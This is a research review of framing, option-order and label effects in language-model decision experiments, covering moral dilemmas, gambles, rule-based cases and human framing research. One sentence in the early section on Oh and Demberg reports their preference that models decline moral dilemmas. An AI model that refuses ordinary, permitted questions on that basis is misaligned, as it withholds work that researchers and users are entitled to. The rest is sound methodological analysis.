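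Oh and Demberg tested whether the models could do the task by adding clear-cut cases in which one option killed people and the other killed nobody. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with (A) and (B), so it could clearly follow the instructions. The accuracy of the smaller Llama 2 fell from 90% to 51%, which is no better than guessing. Its failures are therefore weak evidence about its moral views.

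Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot weigh moral values reliably. But a model may also change its answer because it has no preference on the feature in question, in which case the labels can determine its choice. The results for dilemmas that varied only one feature suggest this. The researchers counted a flip unless the model gave the same answer to the original prompt, a changed prompt, and the changed prompt with (A)/(B) labels. Tossing a coin would give a flip rate of 75%. Llama 3.1 70B had a rate of 16% for humans against pets, 22% for larger against smaller groups, and 70% for men against women. It was fairly steady on the choices where most people have a firm view and close to random on gender, where having no preference is not a failure of moral reasoning.

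Huang found a similar pattern after asking newer models to choose between courses of action and, separately, to rate each one. The wording and order of the answers influenced a model's choice most in dilemmas where its ratings were nearly tied, and had little influence where the ratings clearly favoured one side.

Oh and Demberg recommend that researchers balance the features across labels, test several versions of every prompt and report how much the results vary. They would also prefer models to decline such dilemmas and explain why.

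### How well counterbalancing works

In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) asked GPT-4 which of two sets of items was more similar to a third. They drew the sets at random, so neither candidate should have been chosen more often. They presented each comparison in 32 versions, covering every combination of order, labels, wording (which set was "closer" or "farther"), and whether the prompt asked for an explanation.

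GPT-4 chose the first candidate 63% of the time and, when the candidates were labelled B and C, chose B 74% of the time. In the most lopsided version, where B came first and the question asked which set was closer, it chose B 92% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random made almost no difference. But when Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer across all 32 versions, each candidate was chosen almost exactly half the time.

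Some researchers still don't repeat the test with the options swapped. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), option A always stood for the larger, younger or higher-status group. As a check, the researchers subtracted 5 or 10 points from the share of answers favouring A, which barely changed their results. But in the worst version of the similarity test, GPT-4 favoured B by 42 points more than an even split, and order and labels matter more in close cases than in clear ones. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore cannot replace swapping the options.

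Counterbalancing the order of the options can make a model look more consistent than it is. A model that always picks the first option will choose the sure option in half the runs under each frame, so its framing gap will be zero even though it ignored the story. If a model answers by position in only half of its runs and shows a 40-point gap in the rest, the measured gap will be 20 points. Researchers therefore need to report the results for each order as well as the average.

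*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that an average can be misleading. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 and models from the Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok families which of two moral violations was worse, where each violation broke a different principle, such as loyalty or fairness. They used six sets of stories, presented every pair in both orders, and checked whether each model's choices formed a consistent ranking of the principles.

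Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the places where no consistent ranking was possible, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and story set. Some of these changes may be minor, since swapping two neighbouring principles counts as a change. Others were drastic; in one of Grok's sets, the top-ranked principle fell to sixth of seven. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged over all sets and orders, they got clear and very similar rankings for four of the five models. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

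### Order and label effects in current models

Whether newer models still show these effects depends on the kind of question. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to four-option exam questions through all four positions and compared each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions. With plain questions in English, the difference was 15 points for a small Qwen3 model, 8 for DeepSeek-V4 and 4 for GPT-5.2. When the prompt began with five sample questions and answers, the difference rose to 57 points for the small model but fell to 7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2 for GPT-5.2. In Chinese, however, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 21 points, even when it was told to think step by step.

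Exam questions probably understate the problem for decision stories. A model that can identify the correct answer is likely to choose it wherever it appears, but a moral dilemma may have no correct answer to keep the choice steady. This would explain why GPT-5.2 was so steady on English exam questions but changed its moral ranking with the order in half of its sets in the study by Wasson and colleagues. The models in that study answered without a reasoning stage.

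The direction of an order effect can also depend on how the question is asked. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), order effects were mostly small, but GPT-5-mini favoured the first option by 16 points when it restated its view freely and the last by 23 points when it had to answer yes or no. A correction designed for one question format could therefore increase the bias in another. *GYROval* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether labels or positions matter more. It recommends rearranging the options as the only workable remedy when researchers can see a model's text but not its answer probabilities.

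### When the scoring creates the shift

A test may record a different answer even when the model's answer has not changed. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they presented each question in 12 templates that varied the instructions, labels and requested answer format.

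They then compared two ways of scoring. The older method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers and records the most likely one, without using the model's written reply. This can go wrong when a template asks for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B". The model's most likely first word is then "I", and the small probabilities of the letters may poorly predict its eventual choice. In the newer method, a second model reads the whole reply and judges whether it matches the correct answer.

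The difference was large on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Under the older method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Using a judge reduced the standard deviation to 0.005 for Gemma-2, and from 0.14 to 0.02 for Llama 2, the main model in Oh and Demberg's first experiments. A judge is not always necessary, since on mathematics problems a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

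These results don't rule out changes in individual answers, because average accuracy can hold steady while rewording makes some answers right and others wrong. In a sample checked by human annotators, 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions were answered correctly in all 12 templates or incorrectly in all 12. On GPQA, a much harder set of science questions, the figure was 52%. Hua and colleagues also never changed the order of the options, so they didn't test order effects.

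The larger difficulty is that their questions have correct answers and most decision stories don't, so a judge has no answer key for a choice between a sure rescue and a gamble. Scoring can still create a false framing gap, particularly when researchers discard unclear replies. Suppose a model favours the sure option in 60 of 100 runs under each frame. In the loss frame, half of those 60 replies begin by refusing to choose who dies, and the researcher discards them. The sure option then has 30 of the remaining 70 answers, or 43%, and the researcher reports a 17-point gap. Discarded replies are common enough for this to matter. Takemoto excluded about 20% of Llama 2's answers but almost none of PaLM 2's.

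Huang tested a way to score such stories without an answer key. The models stated their decisions in their own words, with no printed options, and judge models recorded which course each had chosen. Two judges from different model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored, and disagreed only about whether the model had committed to either course. Swapping the order of the options given to the judges changed none of the recorded choices.

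That reliability depends on giving the judge an easy task. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original machine-learning experiment with a flawed version of it. They often picked the original when the two were shown in one order but not the other, and they usually did better when the original came first. It is therefore safer to have a judge identify the decision in a reply than to have it choose the better of two replies.

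### Framing gaps in counterbalanced tests

Order and labels cannot explain every framing effect, because some studies control for both. In 2022, Jones and Steinhardt tested GPT-3 on versions of the disease problem that placed the gamble in both positions and under both labels. With odds close to those in the original problem, GPT-3 rarely chose the gamble when the options described people saved, and chose it more often when they described deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand also randomised the option order and still found the large gaps.

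*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) also suggests that wording can matter more than position. The framing of a source influenced the choices of Google's Gemma 4 about four times as much as the order of presentation did. This result comes from one model and a different kind of framing from gains and losses, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere.

The argument that the shifts come from the test is strongest against claims about what a model values, such as a preference for women over men, when those claims rest on one arrangement of the options. It is much weaker for gain–loss framing, where large gaps remain after counterbalancing and single-letter replies leave little room for scoring errors.

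## The view that reasoning models and explicit rules remove the effect

Supporters of a third view expect the effect to disappear entirely or almost entirely when a model reasons at length or has an explicit rule to follow. The large gain–loss gaps that remain after counterbalancing come from models that answered without a reasoning stage. Chandramouli and Gernand, for example, had all six of their models answer directly.

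Both parts of this view are plausible. A model that works through the loss version of the disease problem can subtract 400 deaths from 600 people and find that 200 will live, the same outcome as in the gain version. A rule can make the wording irrelevant. If a lender must refuse anyone with a credit score below 680, an applicant with a score of 672 should get the same answer however the application is phrased. But the evidence for reasoning comes mainly from gambles, and the evidence for rules comes mainly from cases that a rulebook decides, so neither shows what happens when calculation can't settle the choice.

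### Three pairs of gambles

Ge and colleagues gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models were widely used systems such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, seven were smaller open models, and six were copies of the open Olmo 3 models saved partway through training.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Better on average as a gain | Better on average as a loss |
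|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 (average 33) | 34% chance of 96 (average 32.64) | A | B |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 (average 4,000) | 3,500 for certain | A | B |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 (average 0.70) | 20% chance of 4 (average 0.80) | B | A |

Some questions stated the amounts and probabilities, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The researchers presented the options in both orders and asked for a letter alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. Each model answered each of the resulting 324 questions ten times at temperature 1.

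Ge and colleagues compared the models with each other, with people, and with a hypothetical risk-neutral chooser who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. The widely used models fell into a reasoning group (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and a conversational group (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). Across the questions, the choices of any two models in the same group correlated above 0.8, while correlations between the groups were typically 0.6 or lower.

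The reasoning models' choices closely followed those of the risk-neutral chooser, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. The conversational models' correlations were below 0.5, and people's was 0.14. Neither group of models resembled people much, since the highest correlation between people and any of these seven models was 0.42.

Ge and colleagues found that the order of the options, and whether they were presented in the gain or loss version, barely affected the reasoning models but strongly influenced the conversational ones. People were more like the reasoning models in both respects. It is surprising that gains and losses seem to have affected people so little, since many experiments have found that people are subject to framing effects. The explanation probably lies in what the loss version changed.

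### What the loss version changed

The two versions of the disease problem describe the same outcomes, but the two versions of the gambles do not. The appendix to the paper shows that the loss version reverses the payoffs, so a 33% chance of winning 100 becomes a 33% chance of losing 100. Winning an amount and losing it are different outcomes, so the versions are different choices rather than two frames of one choice. Psychologists call a switch in preference between such choices the reflection effect, and distinguish it from a framing effect.

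The researchers' formula for frame consistency takes this reversal into account. If g is the share of answers choosing option A in the gain version and l is the share choosing it in the loss version, the score is 1 minus the average of |g − (1 − l)|. A model therefore scores well by choosing opposite options in the two versions. That is right for a risk-neutral chooser, but other choosers can get the same score, as the second pair of gambles shows:

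| Chooser | Takes the 5,000 gamble as a gain | Takes it as a loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Follows prospect theory | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the certain amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The second row follows from the square-root version of prospect theory. An 80% chance of 5,000 is worth 0.8 × √5,000, or about 57, and a certain 3,500 is worth √3,500, or about 59. A person who values money this way takes the certain gain but gambles on the loss. This is the human pattern that framing tests are designed to detect, yet it gets a perfect score. The person in the last row has a coherent dislike of risk and scores zero.

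The high human score is therefore less surprising. People's answers were more evenly divided than the models', and an even split in both versions scores 1 whatever the reason for it.

The reasoning models' scores are easier to interpret because these models generally took the higher average gain and the lower average loss, as the risk-neutral chooser would. The loss version is a useful positive control because the better option changes with the payoffs. The reasoning models passed it, and the conversational models often did not. But the experiment did not test whether a model gives the same answer to two descriptions of the same outcomes, so it can't show that reasoning removes the framing effect.

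### What the paired open models show

A commercial reasoning model may differ from a conversational one in size, training text and much else. Ge and colleagues therefore compared open models that have both a conversational and a reasoning version. They fitted a form of prospect theory to each model's choices, including a measure of decisiveness. A value near zero means that the model chose almost at random, and the maximum of 1,000 means that it nearly always took whichever option the fitted theory valued more. These are the results for questions that stated the probabilities:

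| Model | Conversational version: gains / losses | Reasoning version: gains / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 / 0.01 | 1,000 / 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56 / 0.01 | 726 / 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

The reasoning version was more decisive in every pair, and its choices were closer to risk-neutral. The conversational Qwen models and GPT-4.1 chose almost at random when the payoffs were losses. Some of the apparent sensitivity to losses may therefore reflect confusion about them rather than a preference for or against risk. The estimates are rough because each fit uses only three pairs of gambles.

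Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups. The Olmo models complicate this conclusion a little. The developers trained the reasoning version on example answers, then trained that model further to make the conversational version. The further training lowered decisiveness from 1,000 to 309 for gains and from 509 to 130 for losses. Training in reasoning was therefore not enough by itself, because later training could partly undo its effect. The later stages of the reasoning version's own training changed its decisiveness little.

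The pairs also leave open whether the training or the thinking matters, because the reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Olmo differ from their partners in training and also write at length before they answer. Asking a conversational model for a mathematical explanation did not have the same effect. For most models, a one-sentence explanation brought choices closer to the risk-neutral ones, but a mathematical explanation often left them further from risk-neutral than the single sentence did. The prompt asked for the letter "plus" an explanation, so a model could write its choice first and justify it afterwards.

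The advantage was also smaller when the models had to estimate the odds from past payoffs. The decisiveness of the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 fell to 7 for gains and 0.82 for losses. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 held up much better. Reasoning seems to help most when the prompt contains the numbers required for the calculation.

### Emotional stories and explicit rules

The main evidence on rules comes from Chun and Elkins's *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026). They wrote nine cases, three each about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage, with a short set of rules for deciding them. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require at least 680, so the correct decision is to refuse.

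Each case came in three conditions. In the affect condition, the person pleaded for an exception and described anxiety, shame or desperation. In the neutral condition, the person thanked the office for its time in a statement of about the same length. In the evidence condition, the facts changed so that the rules required a different decision. The researchers varied the strength of the emotion and the fluency of the writing, and ran each prompt 20 times at temperature 0. They tested six models, from the small Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

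Unlike the disease problem, this test adds an irrelevant story to the case and leaves the description of the options unchanged. The stories made almost no difference on average. The rate of favourable decisions was 0.1 percentage points lower with the emotional statement than with the neutral one (95% confidence interval −2.3 to +2.1), and the individual models' shifts ranged from −1.3 to +1.4 points. Small conversational models were about as steady on average as the more advanced ones, so the result is better evidence for the value of rules than for the value of reasoning.

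Chun and Elkins interpret this as near-total immunity to emotional framing, but the data show a negligible shift only for the six models together. They treated shifts within 3 points of zero as negligible. The interval for the combined models falls inside that range, but the interval for every individual model extends beyond it. GPT-5-mini's interval runs from −5.5 to +2.8 points, so a reduction of 5 points is still possible.

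A single comparison of 20 emotional with 20 neutral runs was far less sensitive. The researchers calculated that it could reliably detect only shifts of 28 points or more. Pooling the runs gives narrower intervals, but repeats at temperature 0 are nearly identical, and there were only nine cases.

The researchers' strongest-sounding statistic, a Bayes factor of 109, depends on the same repeats. It means that the data are 109 times as likely if the stories have no effect as under the alternative the researchers considered. With their method, a measured effect of exactly zero gives a factor equal to the square root of the number of answers, which is about 110 for 12,113 answers. The study had only 648 distinct combinations of model, case and statement (6 × 9 × 12). Counting each combination once would limit the factor to about 25, which still favours no average effect, but much less strongly.

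An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Chun and Elkins counted 759 cases in which the decision differed between the emotional and neutral statements, 373 from refusal to approval and 386 from approval to refusal. These 759 cases are 6.3% of the total, but the paper's figures for individual models imply rates from about 8% to almost 20%, and it does not explain the discrepancy. The stories did not shift decisions consistently in one direction, but some decisions depended on which statement the prompt contained. The paper does not compare these changes with the models' disagreement on identical prompts, so it is unclear how many changes the statements caused.

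The neutral statement was not quite neutral either, since one version includes a reminder to decide based strictly on the admissible information and rules. That reminder should have made the two conditions differ more, so it does not explain the lack of an average shift. A version with no statement would have been a better baseline.

The comparison with people is weaker still. Chun and Elkins say that models resist such stories 110 to 300 times as well as people do, but they took the human figures from earlier research on other tasks and had no people decide these nine cases. A loan officer who must apply a cut-off of 680 might also refuse an applicant with a score of 672, even after reading a moving letter. A fair comparison would give people the same rules and statements.

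### Why a null result needs a positive control

Without the evidence condition, a model that always gave the same answer, such as refusing every application, could be mistaken for one that resists emotional stories. Chun and Elkins report that the models passed this condition 84.4% of the time, which they take as proof that the models could change their decisions when the facts required it.

It is unclear how many runs the 84.4% figure is based on. The paper reports 12,960 model calls in total, which is exactly the number needed for the emotional and neutral statements alone (9 cases × 12 statements × 20 runs × 6 models), and a pass rate of 84.3% under each of those two conditions. The 84.4% may therefore measure ordinary accuracy rather than the response to changed facts. Ordinary accuracy is still informative here, because the correct decision was unfavourable in six cases and favourable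 in three, so a model that always refused would have scored only 67%.

A better positive control would change one fact at a time and report the size of the response next to the size of the framing effect. In the mortgage case, it could raise the score from 672 to 690. If approvals then went from nearly none to nearly all, while an emotional letter left them unchanged, the reader would know that the model read the score and ignored the letter. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that return decisions instead of text, includes a related check that swaps the descriptions of the options. A model should change its answer after the swap unless it responds only to the options' names.

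The control should also be about as difficult as the test. Most of Chun and Elkins's cases require only comparing a number with a threshold, which leaves little room for a story to affect the decision. In one triage case, the emotional and neutral conditions gave identical results, with a confidence interval of zero width. A case that is just above the threshold in one respect and doubtful in another would be a harder test.

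Chun and Elkins tested whether the models needed an explicit warning. In three of the open models, they compared an instruction to ignore the story, a milder instruction to rely on the facts and rules, and no instruction about the story. The average shifts were −1.3, −2.4 and −2.7 points, and all three intervals included zero. They conclude that the models' resistance is intrinsic. But the rulebooks bar decisions based on hardship or distress, so unless the researchers removed those rules too, the third version still included an instruction to disregard such stories.

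### Reasoning models outside gambles and rulebooks

The results look very different when models give advice. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 for advice on personal decisions, each model's recommendation changed between gain and loss wording in about a third of comparisons, even though Gemini was in the reasoning group in the study of gambles. Gemini's recommendations changed less often with conversational wording, but they still changed in some comparisons.

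These prompts changed only how the odds were described, so they test framing more directly than the gambles do. Both reasoning models often failed this test, though nearly always by switching to or from "uncertain".

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested more directly whether thinking reduces bias, using 30 business decisions, five for each of six biases. Models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options. Kraishan compared reasoning and conversational models from four families. For GPT-5.1, Kraishan ran the same model with thinking on and off, which held its training constant, unlike the comparisons between paired open models. Kraishan also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking on and off.

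The bias score was the change in a model's average answer between the plain and biased versions, as a share of the scale. Regardless of direction, GPT-5.1's answers shifted by 24% of the scale with thinking off and 30% with it on, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaged over the four families, the reasoning models' answers shifted by 3 percentage points more than those of their counterparts, with an interval from −1 to +7. More thinking did not reliably reduce the shift in any model.

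On the five framing questions, all seven models moved in the opposite direction from people, by an average of 34% of the scale. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have overcorrected the human bias. The questions or the scoring might also be responsible, since the score depends on how the expected direction was coded and, for some questions, on reversing the scale. Five questions are too few to tell which explanation is right. The result is a reason to doubt that reasoning always helps, but it is weak evidence of how large framing effects are in general.

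The models also did little reasoning, though more might help. Kraishan raised the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used only about 117 each time and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged no more than about 620. DeepSeek-R1 used around 1,600. Given such short reasoning, the 1,500-token limit that Zhang and colleagues set for GPT-5 and Gemini may not have mattered much.

### Reconciling the results

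The most promising explanation is that reasoning helps when calculation can find a best answer. One option in each gamble has a higher average payoff, and each loan application either meets the rules or fails them. The advice prompts provide neither payoffs to compare nor rules to apply. For example, someone with a 60% chance of a good outcome from a friend's startup doesn't say how much a success would bring or how badly a failure would hurt. A model can work out that a 60% chance of success means a 40% chance of failure, but it still has to judge whether those odds are good enough.

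Reasoning also helped selectively in Knipper and colleagues' survey of eight biases. According to Kraishan, two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing more than other models did but had no similar advantage on the other biases.

Chandramouli and Gernand's study indirectly supports the idea that framing matters less when there is a clear best answer. At first, neither option in their stories is clearly better, and in half of the stories the sure option and the gamble have the same average outcome. Models could then read up to four cards with more details, most of which counted against the gamble. GPT-4.1's framing gap fell from 62 points without cards to 4 points with four cards, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 79 to 32, perhaps because the cards gave the models a clear reason to prefer one option. But GPT-4o-mini's gap rose from 60 to 66 points. The cards also described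 outcomes in both gain and loss terms, which could also have reduced the gaps.

A story's subject may also affect a model's choices, and bare gambles have no story. Payne (2025) ran a large experiment on prospect theory in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, using five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without thinking. Payne suggests that models may have learned from language itself how people's decisions depend on context. If so, a model could calculate correctly when given a list of gambles and still respond to the word "die" in a story about a hospital.

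A forced choice explains the difference less well, because all of Chandramouli and Gernand's models had to choose A or B, and their gaps were among the largest in any of these studies. But forcing a choice can hide an effect when a model strongly prefers one option. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) found this in Jev, a model built for fast decisions that returns a probability for every option. In a version of Tversky and Kahneman's original problem, Jev chose the certain option in every gain run and 97% of loss runs, but it gave the gamble a probability about 34 percentage points higher in the loss frame. In a rewritten problem, Jev always chose the certain option, but the loss frame lowered the gamble's probability by about 11 percentage points.

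Framing appears to shift Jev's probabilities but barely affect its choices. A company that acts only on the choice might never notice the shift. But a company that sends a case to a human whenever the probability falls below 80% could treat the same case differently depending on the frame.

The option to answer "uncertain" accounts for part of the difference, because it makes small shifts visible. In Zhang and colleagues' counts, answers still change in 11% to 13% of comparisons across the seven models if "uncertain" is treated as "no", and in 20% to 22% if it is treated as "yes". The effect therefore includes more than moves between "uncertain" and one neighbouring answer, though these figures don't predict what the models would do if forced to choose.

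Zhang and colleagues also explicitly instructed three models to identify the chances of both success and failure and to base their advice on the probabilities, whatever the wording. The change rate fell from 34.2% to 22.8%, but stating both chances in the prompt lowered it much more. Chun and Elkins's models may have been so consistent because their rules specified both what to ignore and what to recommend, while this instruction specified only what to ignore.

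This explanation could be tested directly by adding a reward for success, a penalty for failure and a decision rule to the advice prompts. If the frame then stopped affecting the answers, the lack of a best answer in the original prompts would be the likely cause of the effect. A second test would use reasoning models on the disease problem and new stories like it, in which both options have the same average outcome and either choice is reasonable. It should run the same models with thinking on and off.

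No one has published framing tests of the leading general-purpose models released in late 2026, including GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. Jev, the subject of tests from September and October 2026, is a specialised model that does not reason at length. The newest general models in the gain–loss studies described here are from the generation of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Later models may well be less affected by framing, particularly on problems they can solve by calculation, but nobody has shown this yet.

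## The view that a frame can be a good reason to decide differently

Some psychologists argue that a speaker's choice of words is evidence, and that a listener who ignores it may decide worse than one who uses it. They reject the assumption, mostly shared by supporters of the other three views, that a sound decision-maker would give the same answer under both frames. If these psychologists are right, some of the shifts that researchers count as bias in language models may be reasonable inferences.

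### What a choice of frame can reveal

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie developed the argument in a series of papers that includes *Framing Effects and Rationality*. Researchers usually call a framing effect irrational if the two descriptions are logically equivalent, meaning that neither can be true without the other, as with "90% of patients survive" and "10% of patients die". Sher and McKenzie hold that, for the effect to be irrational, the descriptions must also be information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of frame.

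McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, explain the difference with a four-ounce measuring cup that has water up to the two-ounce line. The cup is both half full and half empty, but speakers are more likely to call it half empty if it was full before. A listener who hears "half empty" therefore has reason to think that someone has poured water out, even though the speaker hasn't said so. Sher and McKenzie call this kind of inference, which relies on knowing how people talk, information leakage.

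People act on such cues without prompting. In one experiment, each participant had a full cup of water and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup, and then to place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. Although both cups now held the same amount, participants were more likely to choose the previously full one when asked for a half-empty cup.

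The same reasoning applies to a surgeon's wording. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (Gigerenzer, 2015) describes a patient who hears either that 90% of patients are alive five years after an operation or that 10% are dead. To decide, the patient needs to know how many survive without the operation, and neither sentence gives that figure. But the surgeon's choice of sentence is a clue to it. In experiments the paper cites, 80% to 94% of participants chose the survival wording when fewer patients survived without surgery, and they chose it less often when more did.

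A short calculation shows how much a patient could learn from a surgeon's choice of wording. Suppose surgeons use the survival wording 85% of the time when the operation improves survival and 50% of the time when it doesn't, otherwise using the mortality wording. (The 85% is within the range found in the experiments, but the 50% is only an illustration.) After hearing the survival wording, a patient who started out thinking the two cases equally likely should put the chance that the operation improves survival at 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.50), or 63%. After the mortality wording, the chance should be 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.50), or 23%. The stated survival rate is the same, but the patient has good reason to be keener on the operation after the survival wording.

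A frame can also reveal the speaker's opinion. Sher and McKenzie described a very impressive or very unimpressive research team to participants and asked them to report its record to a manager. Participants were more likely to report successes rather than failures if the team was impressive. A manager who gives a bigger budget to a team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50 may therefore be responding sensibly to an implied recommendation.

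### Whether the inference causes the effect

People could draw these inferences and still respond mainly to the pleasant sound of a word like "survive". Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, found a way to separate these two influences. They asked students to imagine recruiting for a college basketball team and to rate a player who either "made 40% of his shots" or "missed 60% of his shots". On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating was 4.93 with the "made" wording and 3.42 with the "missed" wording.

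Another group read the same descriptions but estimated how a typical player performs. On average, students who had read "made" estimated that a typical player makes 42% of his shots, while those who had read "missed" estimated 49%. The researchers then passed each estimate to a student in a third group, who also read that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. Although no one in this group saw a one-sided description, their ratings averaged 5.50 with estimates from "made" readers and 4.46 with estimates from "missed" readers.

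The inference alone produced an effect about half as large as the wording did (0.40 standard deviations against 0.81), though the difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to infer what is typical, showed a much smaller framing effect for the player. But the framing of a medical treatment affected them as much as it affected everyone else.

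If people treat a frame as a message, they should discount it when the speaker couldn't choose the words or has a reason to mislead. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested both predictions in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people. The framing effect was consistently weaker when the speaker and listener were competitors, as the leakage account predicts. Limiting the speaker's choice of frame weakened the effect only sometimes, mainly when each person saw both frames. This second result fits the account less well, because listeners can't learn what a speaker thinks from a frame the speaker had to use.

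The account also does not easily explain the disease problem, the basis for many tests of language models. A surgeon's wording describes a single operation, whereas "saved" or "die" applies to both of the disease programmes. Even if "saved" hints at optimism, it is unclear why that should favour the sure programme over the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has established this link. Gigerenzer thinks the hint lies in the wording of the sure option, which mentions the 200 people who will be saved but not the 400 who won't. That is possible, but the omission could matter for other reasons.

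### Choices with no best answer

McKenzie and colleagues have a second argument, which applies even when a frame carries no information. A change of choice proves a mistake only if one of the options was better for the chooser all along. The standard theory guarantees this by assuming that preferences are complete, so that for any two options a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone exactly indifferent between two job offers would prefer either one if it paid a dollar more. But people often have no preference between two options, and still have none after one is slightly improved.

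One reason is that people's values are imprecise. Suppose someone looking for a flat cares two to three times as much about quiet as about space, and can't be more exact. A flat that scores 5 for quiet and 5 for space beats one that scores 4 and 6, because the second flat gains only one point of space for a lost point of quiet, which is worth at least two. But if the second flat scores 4 and 7.5, it is better if quiet matters twice as much as space and worse if quiet matters three times as much. The person's values don't determine which of these flats is better, so picking the first after one description and the second after another would not be a mistake.

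Values can also conflict. In the disease problem, a person may want both to guarantee that some people survive and to give everyone a chance. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that each frame may bring a different aim to mind, and that both are legitimate.

This argument can excuse a shift, but it doesn't by itself explain why most people shift in the same direction. Two choices that are acceptable separately can also be bad together. Suppose a person chooses a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and then chooses a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of being $240 up and a 75% chance of being $760 down. The opposite choices would have given a 25% chance of being $250 up and a 75% chance of being $750 down, which is better in both cases. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent choices can combine badly,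 but doubt that this happens much outside the laboratory. The problem could matter more for a model that makes thousands of related decisions for one company.

People also disagree about whether the two versions should get the same answer, a judgement that Tversky and Kahneman left to the decision maker. McKenzie and colleagues showed participants both versions of a slightly modified disease problem and told them that only the framing differed. Participants rated answering the two versions differently at 0.4 on average, on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable). The average was 1.3 among the roughly one fifth of participants who had just answered them differently. Reading arguments for and against consistency barely changed these views. The figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question, and people may tend to defend an answer they have just given.

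### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

Mandel (2015) raises a different objection in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, that readers may not take the two versions to state the same facts. In ordinary speech, a number often sets a minimum. Someone who asks for three volunteers will usually be happy with four. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, and "400 people will die" means at least 400, the first programme is better than the second, and it is sensible to prefer it.

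Mandel tested this with a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region. After choosing, 64% of participants said they had read the number in the sure option as "at least" that many, 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as a minimum. When the sure option gave both halves of the outcome, such as 200 people saved and 400 not saved, only 24% read the number as a minimum and the frame no longer affected choices. Context also affected how people read the number, and 71% took "200" to be a maximum in a version of the disease problem that explained there were only 200 vaccines.

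These participants reported their readings after they had chosen, so they may have picked whichever reading made their choice look reasonable, an objection Yeo discusses in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*. A more direct test is to add the word "exactly" to the options, as Mandel had done in an earlier experiment. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. But there were only about 38 people per version, and the reduction could be due to chance (p = .293).

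Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people per version and reported the results in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada. They found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" in the text (p < .001). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using the same word in a yearly classroom demonstration. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 25% in the loss frame.

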